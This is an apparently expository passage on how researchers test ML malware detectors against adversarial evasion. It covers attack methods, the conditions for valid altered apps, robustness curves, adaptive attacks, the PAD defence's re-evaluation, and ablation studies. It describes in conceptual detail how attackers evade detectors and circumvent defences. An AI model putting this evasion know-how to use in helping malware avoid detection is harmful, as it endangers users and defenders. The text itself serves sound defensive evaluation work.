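Resistance to adversarial examples can regress in the same way. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven hardened image classifiers. When they replaced one with another that was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of test images were still newly vulnerable to attack. In one case, they trained the replacement model further on unaltered images, penalising it for misclassifying images that the old model had classified correctly.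 Its error on unaltered images fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, but its error under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%.

Angioni and colleagues then included adversarial examples in that further training and penalised the model for losing resistance that the old one had. The error under attack stayed at 40.5%, and the share of newly vulnerable images fell only slightly, from 5.3% to 4.9%. These percentages come from tests on small photographs and may not hold for malware. But a vendor could run a similar check before each release by attacking the old and new detectors separately, starting from the same malicious programs, and counting those that evade only the new one.

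## How are the adversarial examples used in tests made and checked?

If a paper reports that a defence stops 90% of attacks, the figure depends on what the researchers counted as an attack. Three criteria help to compare such claims. The first, the generation and evaluation of adversarial examples, covers how researchers altered the malware and whether they confirmed that it still worked. The second, robustness analysis, measures how a defence performs as the strength of the attack and the attacker's knowledge vary. The third, component analysis, measures what each part of the defence contributes. The examples need checking first because both analyses depend on them.

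### What each method assumes about the attacker

Gradient-based methods assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters. The gradient shows how fast the loss L rises as each feature increases. The fast gradient sign method, developed for images, takes one step in that direction:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

Here ε is the size of the step, and the sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each feature. If ε is 0.1 and the gradient is (0.4, −0.02, 0.1), the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Fractional changes like these work for pixels but not for permissions, which an app either requests or doesn't.

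Attacks on malware detectors often add whole features to an app. Bhusal and Rastogi describe one such attack by Grosse and colleagues. At each step, it finds the absent feature that would do most to make the app look benign and changes its value from 0 to 1. It stops when the detector's verdict changes or it reaches a limit on the number of changes. Grosse and colleagues add only manifest entries, to reduce the risk of breaking the app.

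Some features can't be changed independently. MaMaDroid, an Android detector, describes an app by the probabilities that a call to one group of system functions leads to a call to another. The probabilities for each group must add up to 1, so changing one without adjusting the others would produce an impossible vector. The attack tool Android HIV avoids this by choosing how many calls to add and then recalculating the probabilities. If 4 of 10 calls from a group lead to network functions, the probability is 0.4. Adding 10 calls that lead elsewhere lowers it to 4 in 20, or 0.2. Every vector then matches some possible set of calls, although this doesn't show that an app containing them would run.

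Search methods need only the detector's output. The attacker tries a change, submits the result and keeps the change if it helps. A numerical score makes this much easier than a malicious-or-benign verdict, because the attacker can see partial progress. ZOO, an attack first used on images, estimates the gradient by measuring scores at two points for each feature, one on either side of the input. A full estimate for 10,000 features would take 20,000 queries, which a vendor might notice. An attack that fails after 100 queries might succeed after 10,000, so the test result is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the query limit.

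Knowledge of malware can also guide the search. Malware Recomposition Variation, an attack on Android detectors, analyses how a malware family has evolved. It ranks possible changes by how feasible they are and how often they have occurred in the family, and uses the ten highest-ranked.

Generative models learn to produce adversarial examples, so the attacker doesn't have to run a new search for each one. MalGAN's generator takes a malicious program's vector and random noise, which lets it produce many variants of the same program. The attacker needs to know which features the detector uses and to obtain the detector's classifications during training, but after that each new example takes little computation.

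A large set of adversarial examples from one generator may contain little variety. If one combination of features evades detection, the generator can repeat it in thousands of vectors, and a detector that learns to recognise that combination will do well on the whole set. This may be why Hu and Tan's retrained detector caught every example in one batch and none in the next.

Transfer attacks use a surrogate, or substitute, model, which the attacker trains on the target's outputs. The attacker then alters existing inputs in the directions that change the substitute's output fastest and sends the new inputs to the target. After several rounds, the attacker runs a gradient attack on the substitute and tries the results on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images often fool a second model with different parameters, even one trained on separate data. The attacker still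 has to know or guess which features matter.

A transfer attack may fail because the detector is robust or because the substitute model is a poor copy of it. Researchers can help readers tell which by reporting how often the two models agree on unaltered files.

Some attackers know nothing about the detector and just disguise the malware. *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (Berger, Dvir and Hajaj, 2022), a survey of attacks that alter real apps, lists at least four such disguises that reduced detection by 100%. All four targeted antivirus products on VirusTotal. The Drebin detector was much more resistant when Demontis and colleagues tested it on malware obfuscated with a commercial tool, so success against one kind of detector is weak evidence of success against another.

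Each attack method can miss weaknesses that another finds, so Li and Li combined several in what they call a max strategy attack. For each program, it tries various attacks with different sets of permitted changes and keeps the version with the highest loss. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30 of 100 programs, testing them separately gives a success rate of 30% for each, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%.

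### Four conditions for a valid example

All these methods can produce a vector that no working program has. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an attack on real programs must meet.

Researchers must first define the available transformations, meaning the edits the attacker can make. For example, they might allow the attacker to add code but not remove any. Without this definition, nobody can tell whether a detector resisted the attack or the attacker had too few options.

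An altered program must also preserve the original's behaviour, not just run. A banking trojan that opens normally but no longer steals passwords isn't malware. No general method can prove that two arbitrary programs behave identically, so researchers rely on edits designed to preserve behaviour, on tests, or preferably on both.

A program is plausible if it would not look artificial to a person inspecting it. A calculator app with 10,000 unused functions might evade a detector but immediately attract an analyst's attention. Plausibility is the hardest condition to measure because there is no agreed standard for how an ordinary app should look.

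Finally, the changes must survive preprocessing, such as a filter that removes code the program can never reach.

Preserving behaviour and surviving preprocessing can conflict, because additions that have no effect on the program are the safest for the attacker but often the easiest for a vendor to identify and remove. Berger and colleagues found that attacks derived from mathematical methods mostly insert content, to avoid breaking the app. They point out that Android HIV inserts instructions that do nothing, which a defender could list automatically. HRAT, an attack on the same detector, instead changes which functions call one another. Those changes are harder to filter out, but a mistake is more likely to break the app.

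### Side-effect features

If an attacker copies a piece of code from a harmless app, every function call, permission and network address in that piece comes with it. Pierazzi and colleagues separate the change that the attacker wanted from the side effects:

x′ = x + δ + η

Here δ is the intended change to the original vector x, η is the change in the side-effect features, and x′ is the vector of the program the attacker actually gets.

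The two-feature detector from earlier shows why η matters. Adding B lowered a malicious app's score from 1 to −0.5. But suppose the only available code with B also contains D, a feature with a weight of +1. The real app then scores −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the detector still catches it, even though a feature-space test would have recorded a successful attack.

Side effects can also help the attacker. If D had a weight of −1 instead, the same piece of code would lower the score to −1.5, which is lower than planned. An attacker therefore has to judge each piece of code by the combined effect of everything in it, as Pierazzi and colleagues did when choosing code for their attack.

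Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on Drebin and on Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin with limited weights. Bhusal and Rastogi report that the attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app for both detectors.

Side-effect features help explain why Sec-SVM's limits didn't stop the attack. In the earlier example with evenly spread weights, the attacker had to add seven features, but one piece of code may contain all seven. The 100% figure is a worst case, because the attacker had perfect knowledge of both models.

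### When can a feature-space test stand in for a real one?

If a real program evades a detector, its feature vector does too. So if no vector that real edits could produce evades the detector, no real program can either. But an evasive vector may not correspond to any working program. In principle, a feature-space test could therefore be a cautious substitute for a test on real programs. It would report some weaknesses that no working program could exploit, but it would never miss a real one.

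In practice, a feature-space test can miss real weaknesses for two reasons. The limits on the simulated attacker may exclude changes that real attackers can make. For example, a test that allows changes to ten features excludes an attack in which a single piece of code changes 40. The search may also fail to find an evasive feature vector within those limits. Berger and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments on Android as evidence that feature-space attacks are not good proxies for attacks on real apps.

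The same problem affects defences that train on altered vectors. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong and colleagues (2019) hardened PDF malware detectors with feature-space attacks and then tested them with attacks that altered real files. The hardening worked for detectors based on a file's content but had limited effect on those based on its structure.

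Both kinds of detector did significantly better when Tong and colleagues built conserved features into the simulated attacks. These are features that an attacker can't change in isolation without destroying the malicious function. For example, if a PDF does its harm through an embedded script, a feature that records the script may be conserved. A simulated attacker who can delete that feature will produce vectors that describe harmless files. Training the detector to call them malicious wastes effort on an attack that cannot happen, and may cause false positives. Requiring the simulation to keep the feature focuses it on changes a real attacker could make.

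Tong and colleagues also found that detectors hardened in feature space resisted a variety of real attacks better than detectors hardened against one real attack. Similarly, in one of the Rubik results, unrealistic examples sometimes gave wider protection than realistic ones. Altered vectors can therefore be useful for training, where an impossible example matters only if it makes the detector worse. They can still be poor evidence in a test, because an impossible example directly distorts the result.

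*Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems* (2025) still calls protection against problem-space attacks an open problem. It proposes ADD, a plug-in meant to make existing detectors more robust against real altered apps, and says that existing Android defences protect only against altered feature vectors. That claim is too broad, since Bostani and colleagues had already hardened Android detectors with two realistic attacks. But it is true of the many defences whose designers never tested them on a program.

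### How often do researchers run the altered apps?

An attack can produce real files that no longer work. In their survey of attacks from 2012 to 2022, Berger and colleagues recorded what kind of functionality test, if any, accompanied each attack. For 20 of the 32 attacks in their table, they list no test of whether the altered apps still worked. For three, the researchers installed and started the apps, and for at least eight they also carried out commands in them.

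This is a poor record, especially as the survey includes only attacks that alter real apps. Papers that alter only feature vectors have no app to run, so the share of all evasion research that checks functionality must be even lower.

Berger and colleagues attribute the missing tests to a common belief that the edits don't damage the app, and argue that this belief isn't enough in practice. They say that most of the mathematically derived attacks and "some" of those designed by working directly on apps lack a test, but in their own table more than half of the second group lack one too.

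All four attacks aimed at detectors that observe a running app included commands, probably because such a detector has to run the app, so a broken one would soon be obvious. A static detector never runs the app, so it will classify a broken one as readily as a working one.

Starting an app is a weak test of whether it is still malicious, because it can open normally and then crash when it first tries to send a stolen message. EvadeDroid and the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues are two of the three attacks checked only this way. Berger and colleagues recommend adding automatic clicks and touches with tools such as MonkeyRunner and DroidBot, but these may not trigger malware that waits for a certain date or for instructions from a server.

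A better test would run the original and altered apps under the same conditions and compare the files they open, the functions they call and the connections they attempt. The original is needed as a baseline because old malware may no longer work. The most popular source of malware in the survey, the Drebin collection, dates from 2010 to 2012, and many of the servers its apps contacted have probably disappeared. If neither version does any harm, the comparison can't show that the alteration preserved the malicious behaviour.

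Researchers don't agree on how many apps to test, but they can learn something useful without running every one. If they choose 50 at random from 5,000 and all 50 work, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 6% of the full set is broken. Berger and colleagues call for a maintained, standard testing environment, and report that one candidate tool, CuckooDroid, no longer worked when they tried it.

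Broken programs can make a defence look weaker than it is if researchers count them as successful evasions. They can also make it look stronger than it is if the alterations leave obvious damage that the detector learns to recognise, because it is then catching files that no competent attacker would send.

The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. Suppose researchers start with 1,000 malicious programs that a detector catches. Their tool alters 900 of them and fails on the other 100. Of the 900 altered files, 810 evade detection, but only 540 of those still do harm.

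| What the researchers count | Calculation | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive files among those the tool produced | 810 ÷ 900 | 90% |
| Evasive files among all programs attempted | 810 ÷ 1,000 | 81% |
| Evasive files that still do harm, among all programs attempted | 540 ÷ 1,000 | 54% |

The last figure best describes what the attacker achieved. Researchers could still report the first as the attack success rate, and readers could not calculate the others unless the researchers also reported the failures.

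### A checklist for judging a test set

- *Did the researchers verify behaviour?* They should say how many altered programs they ran, what they did with them, and whether the originals still worked in the same environment. If they relied on edits that are safe by design, a random sample should confirm it.
- *Was the attack absent from the defender's training?* A detector hardened with one tool will often recognise that tool's other output. The two sets should also come from different original programs, since a variant of a training file is an easy test even if another attack produced it.
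- *Are the permitted changes stated?* The description should cover the kinds of edit, their number or size, and any cleaning that the defender applies first. A limit counted in features should say whether side effects use it up. The researchers should also identify the exact files. AndroZoo changes constantly, and Berger and colleagues found that studies don't publish the hashes (digital fingerprints) that would show which of its harmless apps they used.
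- *Are there several types of attack?* Bhusal and Rastogi recommend both white-box and black-box attacks, and warn that resistance to weak ones such as the fast gradient sign method doesn't establish robustness. At least one attack should be adapted to the defence. The results should include the share of programs that evade detection under any of the attacks, as well as the rate for each.
- *Did the researchers count failed attempts?* They should report how many programs they started with, how many the tool could alter, how many altered versions evaded detection and how many of those still worked. For a search attack, they should also count the programs on which it ran out of queries.

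## How is the robustness of a defence measured?

Even a carefully checked set of adversarial examples tests a defence against only one attacker. An attacker who knows more about the detector, changes more of each program or searches for longer may do far better, so a robustness analysis repeats the test while varying the attack.

### What to vary

The main factors are the attacker's knowledge, the amount of change allowed, the number of queries and the type of attack.

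*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the detector. Random numbers drawn afresh for each file meet this test, but a fixed random number added to every score does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the observed scores with the expected ones.

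Like Pierazzi and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues consider limiting attackers to small changes less relevant to malware than to images. Tests on malware should therefore include large changes as well as small ones.

Extra queries can help even an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals. In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested their Android defence with a mimicry attack, which alters malware to resemble a harmless app. The attacker makes one version of the malware for each harmless app and uses any version that evades detection. On one dataset, the defence caught 83.7% of the malware when the attacker imitated one harmless app, 59.9% with ten and 53.7% with thirty.

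The type of attack can matter even more. Li and colleagues also tested KDE, a defence that flags files whose activations inside the network look unusual. KDE caught 98.1% of malware altered by a version of the fast gradient sign method, which changes many features, but none of the malware altered by Grosse and colleagues' attack, which adds one influential feature at a time.

### Reading a security evaluation curve

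A security evaluation curve plots a detector's performance against the strength of the attack, which for binary features is usually the number of features changed. Against the best possible attacker, the height of the curve at k changes would be

D(k) = share of malicious programs still detected after the worst permitted change to at most k features

The left-hand end of the curve, D(0), is the ordinary detection rate, and the right-hand end is the detection rate that remains when the attacker can change as much as he likes. A steep drop means that a few edits are enough to evade the detector. Some papers plot the attack success rate instead, so their curves rise.

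Biggio and colleagues used such curves to compare eight spam filters, which combined two kinds of linear model with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. A simulated spammer with perfect knowledge added or disguised a growing number of words in each message. Without an attack, the filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test gave the designer no reason to prefer one. Every filter got worse as the spammer changed more words, and all the spam got through by 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter.

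D(k) cannot rise as k grows, because an attacker who may change 20 features can choose to change only 10. If a measured curve rises, the attack has failed to find the most evasive changes available. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they plotted detection against the number of steps an attack had run. For KDE and two other defences, detection fell and then recovered, because the attacks kept altering files until the changes were large enough to be detected. A real attacker would have stopped when detection was lowest, so the lowest detection rate is the figure to report.

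### Attack success, detection under attack and certified accuracy

Suppose researchers attack two detectors with the same 1,000 malicious programs.

| | Caught before the attack | Caught after | Attack success rate | Detection rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 950 | 570 | 40% | 57% |
| Detector B | 700 | 490 | 30% | 49% |

A catches 80 more malicious programs than B under attack, but B looks more robust if the paper reports only the attack success rate. That rate measures the share of a detector's original detections that were lost, and B detected fewer malicious programs before the attack. A vendor cares more about the detection rate under attack, but that rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a detector is robust or just good at detecting ordinary malware. A paper should report both rates, or at least the counts behind them. Attacking only malware that every detector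 caught beforehand makes the success rates comparable, but leaves out the malware that a weaker detector missed.

The comparison also assumes that the detectors have the same false-positive rate. Suppose A wrongly flags 1% of harmless files and B only 0.1%. To match B's rate, the vendor raises A's threshold. A then catches 800 of the programs before the attack and 400 after it. The attack success rate against A is 50% and its detection rate under attack is 40%, so B is better on both measures.

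Certified accuracy is the share of files that a detector classifies correctly with a proof that no change within a set limit would alter the result. For malware alone, it gives a lower bound on the detection rate under attack, while any actual attack within the same limit gives an upper bound. For example, if proofs cover 350 of 1,000 malicious programs against up to ten changes, and the strongest known attack with ten changes leaves 490 detected, the true detection rate is between 35% and 49%. Better attacks or proofs could narrow this range.

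*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have attacked certified defences too, for example with the "Shadow Attack". A correct proof holds for every change within its limit, so such an attack has to use something the proof doesn't cover, such as larger changes. A certified figure therefore means little unless the limit is reported with it.

### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

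Many defences add a component to the malware detector, such as a second model that looks for signs of tampering. An oblivious attacker doesn't know about this component and tries only to fool the malware detector. An adaptive attacker tries to fool both, for example by minimising

malware score + λ × tampering score

where λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding the second model. The attacker can try many values of λ and keep the one that works best.

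Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. An existing attack may fail only because it was designed for a different defence. They therefore regard resistance to such oblivious attacks as a bare minimum, and as very little evidence of how a defence will fare later.

Experience with image classifiers supports this view. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attacker who follows the gradient but don't eliminate the inputs that fool the classifier, and adaptive attacks got past all seven.

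A single design choice can obfuscate the gradient. The k-Winners Take All defence, for example, keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can then switch different values on and off, so the output jumps and the gradient is useless to an attacker. The attacker can instead search using the scores the model returns.

Attackers have standard ways round other obstacles. If a defence cleans each input with a filter that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the real filter but use a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

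Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They then chose 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, using existing techniques and simpler attacks than those in the original papers. Some designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Others had used attacks that optimised a quantity that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have missed an evasive input.

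Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. A paper's description of its test as "adaptive" is therefore weak evidence that the test was rigorous. Readers also need to know what the attack optimised, how long it ran and which alternatives the researchers tried.

### PAD's two detectors and its guarantee

PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection) shows how the result for one defence can change from test to test. It uses two neural networks that read the same 10,000 features of an Android app. One, the malware detector, labels the app malicious or benign. The other, the adversary detector, gives a score that should be high if somebody has altered the app.

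PAD accepts the malware detector's verdict unless that verdict is benign and the adversary score is above a threshold. In that case, PAD replaces the verdict with "not sure", which calls for further analysis. An attacker therefore has to obtain a benign verdict and keep the adversary score at or below the threshold.

Li and colleagues trained both networks on simulated attacks. For each malicious app x, the inner step looks for the altered version x′ that maximises

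L(x′) − λ × g(x′)

where L is the malware detector's loss and g is the adversary score. The search runs three versions of the gradient method PGD side by side and keeps the best result at each step.

The guarantee concerns this search. A method that follows the gradient uphill can get stuck on a minor peak. To prevent this, Li and colleagues made g convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere. Subtracting enough of it from a smooth loss leaves a function with only one peak. For example, if the loss never curves upwards by more than 4 and g always curves upwards by at least 2, any λ above 2 is enough. Under such conditions, they prove that after T steps

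remaining gap to the best attack ÷ initial gap ≤ exp(−r × T ÷ d)

where d is the number of features and r, which is at most 1, depends on how sharply the two functions curve. They also prove that the outer step, which adjusts the malware detector, converges.

PAD's guarantee is much weaker than certified robustness. Li and colleagues call PAD a provable defence, but their proof doesn't identify any app whose verdict an attacker can't change. The bound is also very loose at the scale they used. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, it guarantees at best that the search closes about 1% of the gap, and guaranteeing half would take at least 6,900 steps. The search may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it. On Malscan, one of their two datasets, the function still curved upwards in some directions, so the conditions of the proof didn't fully hold.

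### PAD under its designers' attacks

Malscan contains 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps. On unaltered apps, PAD's detector missed 0.4% of malware, compared with 1.9% for an undefended network, but its false-positive rate was 8.6%, compared with 2.7%.

PAD did far better than the alternatives against oblivious attacks, which target only the malware detector. It caught 96.7% of the malware altered by the stepwise mixture of attacks, while four other defences with an adversary detector caught between 6.0% and 26.7%. PAD was weakest against the mimicry attack that used thirty harmless apps, catching 65.5% of the altered malware.

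Li and colleagues then ran 18 adaptive attacks. PAD caught at least 83.45% of the malware under every attack except mimicry, where detection fell to 53.7%. On the other dataset, Drebin, they made PAD more resistant to mimicry by giving altered malware more weight in training. Detection under mimicry rose from 74.3% to 85.3%, but the F1 score on unaltered apps fell from about 90% to 78%.

Two of the adaptive results should have raised doubts about the attacks. PAD caught slightly more malware when the stepwise mixture attack used knowledge of the adversary detector (97.5%) than when it didn't (96.7%). Extra knowledge shouldn't hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. Six other adaptive attacks left detection at 99.65%, exactly the rate with no attack. In their published checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to verify that adaptive attacks outperform all others, according to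 a revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018).

Li and colleagues turned three of the attacks into real apps and compared PAD with commercial scanners. PAD performed about as well as Microsoft's scanner, better than those of McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, and worse than those of Avira and ESET-NOD32. The comparison is uneven. PAD was at a disadvantage because the attacker knew its features but not the scanners', but it benefited from a false-positive rate too high for any consumer scanner. In samples of 100 apps from each source, roughly 15% to 24% of those that had worked before the alteration failed an automated test afterwards, so some of the apps counted as attacks no longer worked.

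### The 2025 re-evaluation

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (May 2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked PAD and the seven detectors that Li and colleagues had compared it with, again using Malscan. One of the seven is an undefended network. Two use adversarial training, AT-rFGSM against one gradient attack and AT-MaxMA against several. The other four have an adversary detector. KDE and DLA check for unusual activations, DNN+ adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, and ICNN is PAD's design without adversarial training.

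Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's main innovation is a new way to round the results of a gradient search. The search produces fractional values, such as 0.3 for a permission, which rounding at 0.5 turns back into 0, undoing the change. Their method instead sorts the features by how far the search has moved them, switches them fully on or off one at a time, and stops as soon as the app evades detection. Against an undefended network, one well-known attack succeeded only 49.5% of the time with the best earlier rounding method but every time with the new one, so poor rounding had made the network appear to resist about half of the attacks.

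Their full attack, σ-binary, also steers the search towards small changes by adding a smooth count of the changed features:

sum of δᵢ² ÷ (δᵢ² + σ) over all features i

where δᵢ is the change to feature i. If σ is small, an unchanged feature adds 0 and a fully changed one adds almost 1. The adaptive version tries to fool the malware detector and the adversary detector together, and runs for up to 10,000 steps.

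The table gives the attack success rates. The oblivious column applies only to defences with an adversary detector, and the last three columns are for adaptive attacks with different limits on how many features the attacker can change. A file that the adversary detector flags counts as malicious.

| Defence | False-positive rate | Oblivious, no limit | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
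|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.1% | – | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE | 5.5% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | 4.3% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN+ | 6.2% | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | 10.6% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.5% | – | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.6% | – | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD | 10.4% | 3.3% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

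PAD stopped nearly every attack until the attacker took its adversary detector into account, after which it stopped about one in 20. Which defence is more robust also depends on how many changes the attacker can make. AT-MaxMA was more robust than PAD at limits of 10 and 50 changes, but PAD was slightly more robust with no limit. Their security evaluation curves therefore cross, and either defence could have ranked first in a paper that reported only one point on the curves.

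The results depend just as much on how researchers count PAD's "not sure" files. In the oblivious test, PAD's adversary detector flagged 96.7% of the altered malware. The attack success rate is 3.3% if those files count as caught, but 100% if they are excluded, because every remaining file evaded detection. The choice also changes PAD's false-positive rate on harmless apps, which is 7.9% without the "not sure" files and 10.4% with them. A fair test has to count these files the same way for harmless apps and malware.

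Most of the fall in PAD's results occurred under existing kinds of attack. The next table compares the success of these attacks on PAD in the two studies, with adaptive attackers and Malscan data in both.

| Attack | Li and colleagues, 2023 | Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ₁ | 15.1% | 69.1% |
| PGD-ℓ₂ | 4.1% | 79.9% |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 0.6% | 75.5% |
| Mimicry | 46.3% (30 harmless apps) | 67.2% |
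| σ-binary | – | 94.6% |

Li and colleagues ran their PGD attacks for 100 to 500 steps, while Jafari and Shameli-Sendi allowed 10,000. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also adjusted the settings for each defence and used the new rounding method for two of the three. The models may also have been trained differently, so the table doesn't show how much each difference affected the results. But it suggests that the 2023 attacks were much weaker than the same methods could produce.

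The re-evaluation also has limits. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi split the apps at random instead of by date. They altered only feature vectors, so the 94.6% was not measured on working malware, although Li and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that side-effect features didn't weaken attacks on these features much. The false-positive rates range from 3.1% to 10.6%, and the most robust defences have some of the highest. If all eight defences were set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would probably catch less altered malware, and their ranking might change.

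### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that one search, with its own permitted changes, settings and running time, didn't find an evasive version, and one may still exist. PAD's 83.45% result depended on Li and colleagues' gradient attacks as much as on PAD, and a more thorough search later overturned it. Failed attacks are better evidence of robustness when the attacks are varied, at least one targets the specific defence, and running them for longer doesn't change the result.

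Testing a defence with random alterations gives even weaker evidence of its robustness. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An attacker chooses alterations deliberately and may find that fault directly.

A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one, but it refutes a defender's claim only if it stays within the limits of that claim. If a defender claims resistance to attacks that change up to ten features, an attack that changes 50 shows a practical limit but does not disprove the claim. PAD's robustness claim has no limit on the number of changes, so the result of the attack with unlimited changes does count against it, to the extent that the altered feature vectors correspond to possible apps.

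Breaking a defence does not prove that the technique is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas behind the defences they broke may still improve robustness. In the 2025 tests, the typical successful attack changed four features on the undefended network, 13 on PAD and 30 on AT-MaxMA. Hardening made evasion more difficult, but by much less than the earlier results had suggested.

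### The minimum a paper should report

*Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) proposes a protocol for comparing malware detectors. It requires time-ordered data, results at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, separate results on a set of evasive malware if one exists, and a record of the feature version used. These requirements would have exposed several weaknesses in the PAD studies. However, the protocol doesn't require an attack designed for the defence under test. A fixed set of evasive files makes detectors easy to compare, but the files were not designed to fool the new defence, so this is an oblivious test.

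Besides meeting the earlier checklist for test sets, a paper should report at least the following if its robustness claim is to be comparable with another:

- *The threat model*, including the limit on queries and anything the defender keeps secret.
- *Ordinary performance*, with the detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold used in the attack tests. Competing defences should have the same false-positive rate, and the paper should say how it counts files that get no verdict.
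- *The counts behind each rate*, including how many malicious programs the detector caught before and after the attack.
- *A security evaluation curve* that runs from no change to the largest change the threat model allows. For black-box attacks, there should be a second curve for the number of queries.
- *Details of the adaptive attack*, which should target every part of the defence, including the quantity it optimised and the settings the researchers tried.
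- *Evidence that the search was thorough*. Success should level off as the attack runs for longer, and the adaptive attack should do at least as well as the oblivious one.
- *The limit behind any certificate*, the share of malware it covers, and the result of the strongest attack within the same limit.
- *The data split, code and trained models*, so that other researchers can attack the same defence.

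## Which part of a defence does the work?

A robustness test gives one result for a whole defence, but many defences have several parts. If a proposal combines adversarial training, an input filter and a second detector, a good overall result doesn't show whether the defence needed all three. Component analysis can show this, usually by removing parts and repeating the tests, which machine-learning researchers often call an ablation study.

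Some Android papers use "component" to mean part of an app rather than part of a defence. The survey by Berger and colleagues lists the "manipulated component" for each attack, which is the app's manifest, its code files or both. Readers can't use that list to judge the parts of a defence, because it describes what attackers change.

### How to remove a part fairly

Suppose a defence combines adversarial training with a filter that cleans incoming files. To measure the filter's contribution, researchers would:

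1. Remove the filter and keep everything else.
2. Retrain any part that depended on it.
3. Reset the detection threshold so that the false-positive rate matches that of the full defence.
4. Measure the detection of ordinary malware, and then of malware altered by an attack adapted to the reduced version.

They would then put the filter back and repeat the test without adversarial training. If a classifier trained on cleaned files is not retrained when the filter is removed, it may do badly on uncleaned files, which would exaggerate the filter's value. The threshold matters because a part that makes the detector flag more files of every kind will also catch more malware.

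*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tests a defence for images by removing one part at a time, retraining the parts that came after it, and adapting the attacks to each version. Its retraining and adapted attacks are a good model to follow.

Ordinary training choices can affect robustness too. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that combines adversarial training with weight decay, which keeps the model's weights small, and random cropping. The effect of adversarial training should be measured against a model that still uses the other two. Comparing it with a model that uses none of the three would attribute their combined effect to adversarial training.

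Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing all of a defence's security parts and attacking what remains. Designers often add parts that have no security purpose, for example to offset a side effect of the defence. A model with only these parts should be easy to attack. If it still looks robust, they are probably obstructing the attack, and the result for the full defence is unreliable as well.

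### Why single removals can mislead

Removing one part at a time can hide the value of parts that do the same job. For example, if either of two screens can block the same attack, removing one leaves the other still able to block it.

| Screens in place | Altered malware caught |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| A only | 80% |
| B only | 80% |
| Both | 80% |

Removing only screen A or only screen B from the full defence changes nothing, but with both removed, the defence catches half as much altered malware. Researchers who tested only the single removals would wrongly conclude that both screens are useless.

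Testing every combination of parts reveals the overlap, but each additional part doubles the number of versions. Six parts give 64 versions and ten give 1,024, and each version may have to be trained and attacked separately. Removing parts only singly and in pairs takes fewer versions, 22 for a defence with six parts, including the full defence. This would reveal the overlap between the two screens above, but not among three screens that can each replace the other two.

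Researchers who have results for every combination of parts can divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what a part adds across all possible orders of adding the parts. Screen A adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 20 points, the same as screen B's.

Some parts of a defence help only in combination, so testing each part alone can miss their value. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), another study of images, found that randomised smoothing on its own did not improve robustness and slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. It gave consistent gains when combined with a method that masks neurons according to their importance.

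Removing one part of a defence may also lower accuracy only slightly, even if that part would help much more on its own. *DiffuseDef* (2024) describes a defence for text classifiers that combines adversarial training with two inference-time steps, denoising and ensembling. Under one attack, the full defence was 84.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 57.1% without denoising, 64.2% without ensembling and 80.3% without adversarial training. The 4.2-point drop measures what adversarial training adds when the other two parts are already there. Adversarial training might add much more to an undefended model.

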